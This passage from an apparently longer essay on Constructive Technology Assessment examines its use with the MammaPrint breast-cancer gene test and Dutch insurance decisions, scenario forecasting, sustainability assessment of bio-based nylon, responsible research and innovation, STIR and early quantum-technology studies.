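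Their main case was the 70-gene signature, sold as MammaPrint. It measures the activity of 70 genes in a breast tumour to estimate the risk that the cancer will spread, which helps doctors and patients decide whether to use chemotherapy after surgery. Doctors already estimated this risk from features such as tumour size, often with a program called Adjuvant! Online, but some women it rated as high-risk had chemotherapy that did them little good. According to *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* (Retèl, Joore and colleagues, 2012), the normal series of trials would have taken at least eight to ten years to bring the gene test into routine use. Hospitals therefore began using it in 2004 with a CTA study attached.

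For *Constructive Technology Assessment (CTA) as a tool in Coverage with Evidence Development* (2009), Retèl, Bueno-de-Mesquita and colleagues surveyed fifteen community hospitals before and after the gene test was introduced. The median hospital took only 1.2 months to introduce it, and most of the changes were in pathology and in decisions about further treatment. They also questioned 77 patients. Women with a high-risk gene result reported more negative emotions, whether or not the clinical estimate agreed with it. Retèl and colleagues link the distress mainly to conflicting results and how doctors explain them, but on these figures the high-risk result itself may have mattered as much.

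The gene test influenced treatment. *A prospective evaluation of a breast cancer prognosis signature* follows 427 of the patients for about five years. Of those with a high-risk gene result, 81 per cent had chemotherapy, compared with 15 per cent of those with a low-risk result. For 124 women, the program indicated a high risk and the gene test a low one. Three-quarters of them had no chemotherapy, and an estimated 98.4 per cent of all 124 were free of distant recurrence after five years. These figures don't show what CTA added, since doctors would have seen the gene results without it.

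### From scenarios to a cost forecast

In their 2012 article, Retèl and colleagues unusually put their scenarios into a cost-effectiveness model. They presented ten scenarios to 80 surgeons, cancer doctors, pathologists and radiotherapists, who voted on whether each was likely to happen within ten years. Everyone expected some doctors to wait for the results of a large trial called MINDACT. Sixty per cent thought a rival test, Oncotype DX, was likely to win the competition.

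The researchers reduced the five scenarios with the most votes to three quantities: how many eligible patients would have the test, how often it would fail for technical reasons, and how often doctors would disregard a result that conflicted with Adjuvant! Online. They then used the model to calculate the extra cost for each quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health) that the test would add.

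| | 2005 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients tested | 3% | 50% | 92% |
| Tests that fail | 27% | 20% | 8% |
| Conflicting results disregarded | 35% | 26% | 8% |
| Extra cost per quality-adjusted life year | €1.9 million | €22,388 | €7,853 |

The article's text gives 14 per cent for failed tests in 2020, but its calculation uses 8 per cent. With a limit of €30,000, the test would be worth its cost from 2010, though the model gave this only a 56 per cent probability for 2010, rising to 73 per cent for 2020.

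Almost all of the improvement came from testing more patients, which is odd because testing more patients of the same kind would normally raise total costs and total benefits together and leave their ratio much the same. In this model, raising uptake alone from 3 to 50 per cent made the average benefit almost sixty times larger and cut the extra cost by a fifth. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how the model represents patients who do not have the test.

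The choice of voters may also have made the forecast optimistic. Most of them already worked with the test, as Retèl and colleagues acknowledge, and patients did not vote, so the group was not very broad by the standards of CTA's founders. One of the researchers was an unpaid member of the supervisory board of Agendia, the company that sells the test.

### What the insurers decided

The study was unusually closely connected to a decision maker, because the Dutch Health Care Insurance Board paid for it. In 2010 the board concluded that the test did not meet the legal standard for basic health insurance, and its successor agreed in 2018. Agema, a member of parliament, asked in writing whether money was the reason for the second refusal, and Bruins, the minister for medical care, replied that cost had played no role (Agema and Bruins, 2018, *Vragen van het lid Agema (PVV) aan de Minister voor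 Medische Zorg*). The assessors feared that more women would develop metastases and die if they skipped chemotherapy because of the test.

Zorginstituut Nederland's *Genexpressietesten bij vrouwen ouder dan 50 jaar en vroeg stadium borstkanker* (2023) changed the position by accepting MammaPrint for certain women over 50. The institute expects about 800 women a year to qualify for either MammaPrint or Oncotype DX, and about 500 of them to avoid chemotherapy as a result. It cites later data from the MINDACT trial, published in June 2022, as the deciding evidence. It had already accepted Oncotype DX for some patients in 2021.

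The cost forecast matches this history poorly. It predicted that 92 per cent of eligible patients would be using the test in 2020, but Dutch basic insurance did not yet cover it that year. The scenario about hesitant doctors was much more accurate, and turned out to fit the insurance authorities too. None of the five scenarios behind the model had the rival test, Oncotype DX, winning, although it did get insurance cover first.

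Dutch law requires care to be demonstrably effective, so a CTA study's findings about logistics or patients' emotions could hardly have reversed a refusal based on survival. Such findings could be more useful once the authorities have accepted a test. In 2023 Zorginstituut Nederland also agreed with doctors and patient organisations on better patient information, new treatment guidelines and a limit of one gene test per tumour. Someone who has watched fifteen hospitals introduce such a test could give useful advice on carrying out these measures.

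Later research improved the scenarios more than their connection to decisions. In *Whole genome sequencing in oncology*, Van de Ven, Simons and colleagues (2021) studied a technique that reads all of a tumour's DNA. They reviewed 70 articles and found 62 factors that help or hinder its use. They built nine scenarios from the most important factors and asked 18 experts for the lowest, highest and most likely probability of each. This is more informative than a vote because it records how unsure the experts are. The scenario in which sequencing becomes a routine, cheaper and faster test had the highest median likelihood, at 68.3 per cent, but the experts disagreed widely about it.

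Asking experts for more estimates did not ensure that their estimates were consistent. In a scenario about patients responding better to treatment, they gave the opening development a median likelihood of 9.3 per cent but the whole scenario 26.1 per cent, although a scenario cannot be more likely than any event in it. Some experts may have been judging the scenario's coherence rather than its likelihood, which is a risk whenever organisers use persuasive scenarios to make forecasts.

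The assessment of TIL therapy for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, was more closely linked to the insurance decision. In this therapy, doctors take immune cells from a patient's tumour, multiply them and return them to the patient. The Netherlands placed it in a scheme for promising treatments that still need evidence, and researchers combined a randomised trial with a broad technology assessment. *Cost effectiveness of treating advanced melanoma* credits the findings with getting the therapy into insured care and treatment guidelines. According to the Netherlands Cancer Institute's *TIL therapy for people with metastatic melanoma covered by basic health insurance*, coverage began on 15 January 2023, after the authorities concluded that the therapy was as effective as the standard treatment. This was a better outcome than MammaPrint's, but the stated reason was again clinical, so the case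 provides little evidence for the value of the organisational and ethical parts of the assessment.

In *Value-based health care frameworks for the health technology assessments of "omics" technologies*, Osti, Taha and colleagues (2025) surveyed organisations about assessing genetic tests and similar technologies. Of the 39 that replied, from 29 countries, 20 had assessed such technologies, and only three of those used a specific framework. One of the three was the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which used CTA. Osti and colleagues report that the institute's framework mostly serves research rather than national reimbursement decisions, since the institute is not a health technology assessment agency. They value the framework's early start and its attention to ethics and organisation. However, it has no standard way of combining qualitative findings with cost-effectiveness, which makes results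 hard to compare.

In Australia, by contrast, the guidelines for the national committee on medical services require assessors to consider ethical and organisational questions and the "value of knowing", meaning the benefit to patients and families of a clear diagnosis even if it does not improve their health. Those guidelines did not come from CTA, but they suggest that broader evidence is more likely to influence a decision when the rules already require it.

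### Constructive Sustainability Assessment

CTA researchers have also tried to combine CTA with life-cycle assessment, another established procedure, in which analysts add up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. It follows international standards, and firms and governments already use the results. But analysts need detailed data, which rarely exist for a new technology, and they have to decide which effects to count. First-generation biofuels, for example, looked much less sustainable once analysts included how growing the crops changed land use elsewhere.

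Matthews, Stamford and Shapira (2019), in *Aligning sustainability assessment with responsible research and innovation*, therefore proposed Constructive Sustainability Assessment, which puts workshops before and after the calculations. In the first stage, formulation, the organisers and participants discuss what sustainability should mean for the technology being assessed, which futures to examine, and where the analysis should begin and end. They are supposed to start from what matters to them, even if nobody can measure it yet.

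Analysts then do the evaluation, in which they usually combine life-cycle assessment with estimates of costs and social effects, and repeat the calculations with different assumptions to find out how uncertain the results are. They also list the concerns they could not measure. In the interpretation stage, participants discuss the results and this list together, ask how someone with other values might read them, and suggest what to do. Their questions can start another round.

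Matthews and colleagues contrast their method, which starts with a technology already promoted as sustainable and examines that promise, with an existing one that starts with a sustainability problem and looks for a solution. They prefer to widen the range of options considered, because a single score would hide the uncertainty in early figures and the disagreement about what sustainability requires. The uncertainty also means that designers still have choices, and a quick verdict could make them give up good ones. The calculations tend to narrow the discussion, since a graph is easier to grasp than a worry without a number, and the closing workshops are meant to widen it again.

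### Nylon from sugar

*Collaborating constructively for sustainable biotechnology* (Matthews, Cizauskas and colleagues, 2019) describes the method's use in a young biotechnology company with about 500 employees. University researchers worked inside the company to study nylon made partly from chemicals that engineered bacteria produce from sugar. They began with four one-hour workshops for twenty employees and a survey that 137 answered. The employees first talked mostly about carbon emissions but went on to poverty, health and jobs. They also insisted that a sustainable product had to be affordable, so the researchers added the minimum selling price to the evaluation.

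Two types of bio-based nylon did less damage to the climate than ordinary fossil-based nylon in all of the simulations, with average reductions of about 65 per cent. A third type, nylon 46, did more damage in 72 per cent of simulations. It contains a bio-based ingredient but needs more of a fossil-based one, adipic acid, whose production releases a powerful greenhouse gas. The bio-based nylons generally did worse on water use, land use and several kinds of pollution.

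Thirty-two employees discussed this in six further workshops. They considered avoiding nylon 46, using raw materials other than food crops, and choosing bacteria partly for how much product they make from each kilogram of sugar. One lesson they drew was that "bio isn't always better". In a follow-up survey, 77 per cent said the process had affected how they thought about bio-based products, though only 42 per cent called the effect moderate or significant. The article lists possible actions but does not report that the company changed or dropped any product.

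Other manufacturers could still use the warning about nylon 46, since they can consult the figures without holding a workshop. This makes it more widely useful than most of the ideas from the Finnish grocery workshop. But the warning came from the life-cycle assessment, and a competent analyst might have found it without the workshops. The workshops themselves contributed the question about price and the employees' second thoughts, which are harder to pass on to another firm.

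All the participants were employees, which probably made it easier to share data and discuss design choices frankly, and so avoided some of the problems with secrecy that Floridi and Strait describe. But it also left out the people most exposed to harm. The evaluation identified health and safety as the most significant social risk, partly because of working conditions on the farms that grow the sugar, but no farm worker helped interpret the evaluation. Matthews and colleagues suggest involving farmers and consumers later, when the company may have fewer choices left.

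### Responsible research and innovation

CTA has probably had its widest influence through research policy. It shifted attention from advising parliaments to sharing responsibility among the people who develop a technology. Matthews and colleagues trace this shift through real-time technology assessment in the United States to responsible research and innovation (RRI) in Europe. An influential version of RRI asks researchers to anticipate effects, include other people, reflect on their own assumptions and respond to what they learn. The first three closely resemble CTA's anticipation, broadening and reflexivity. Britain's research council for engineering and physical sciences adopted the main elements, and the European Commission brought RRI into its funding programmes. Researchers who have never heard of CTA may now meet its questions in grant applications.

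Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014), in *Adapt or perish?*, describe earlier funding for related work. From 1990, the US human genome programme set aside 3 to 5 per cent of its research budget for ethical, legal and social questions, compared with the 1 per cent that Daey Ouwens and his colleagues had proposed for Dutch technology subsidies. The European Union began to fund similar research in 1994. Zwart and colleagues also credit CTA with changing the social scientist's role from expert to mediator between separate worlds.

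They are less enthusiastic about RRI. They think its interactive and anticipatory side was not new, and that its distinguishing feature was a greater emphasis on jobs, competitiveness and cooperation with industry. Funding agencies introduced the term before it had a settled meaning, and researchers had to describe their work in its language to get money. If they are right, CTA's terms were adopted more widely than its aims. Their evidence is what people wrote about RRI, not how projects were run, so it cannot show how often this happened. But Matthews and colleagues also found that RRI offered little practical guidance and that researchers had seldom applied it to technologies at an early stage.

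Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), developed by Erik Fisher of Arizona State University, sets out a much more specific procedure. It places a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory, typically for about twelve weeks. The visitor regularly asks researchers what decision they are facing, what they are taking into account, what else they could do and what might follow. Participants have reported becoming more aware of the social side of routine choices, and some have changed safety practices or the design of an experiment. The visiting scholars wrote most of these accounts themselves.

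STIR connects assessment to decisions more closely than any grant condition does, because researchers are asked about a decision while they are still making it. Van Merkerk's scientist, who could change nothing until his next project began, might have found STIR more useful than an afternoon workshop. But STIR mostly produces changes that a laboratory can make by itself. A chemist can replace a solvent after a STIR conversation, but cannot decide whether a supermarket will stock the product or a regulator will approve it.

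Researchers have recently begun to apply CTA to quantum technologies. For *Constructivist Technology Assessment in Quantum Research Ecosystem*, a 2026 conference paper, Gercek, Seskir and colleagues interviewed quantum researchers in several countries about how they judge their own field. The interviewees constantly assessed it as part of their ordinary work. They were torn between sweeping promises and more practical views of what the technology could do. Some expected demonstrations soon, while others expected infrastructure to change slowly over decades.

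This is an early step in a CTA exercise, comparable to the interviews that NanoNed's analysts held before they wrote any scenarios. It also fits De Jong's advice to examine the promises first when a technology is immature. Gercek and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and leave scenarios, other groups and effects on society to later work. They spoke only to researchers, who are enactors in CTA's terms. The technology's progress might look quite different to a bank deciding when to replace its encryption, or to a ministry choosing between quantum computers and something else.
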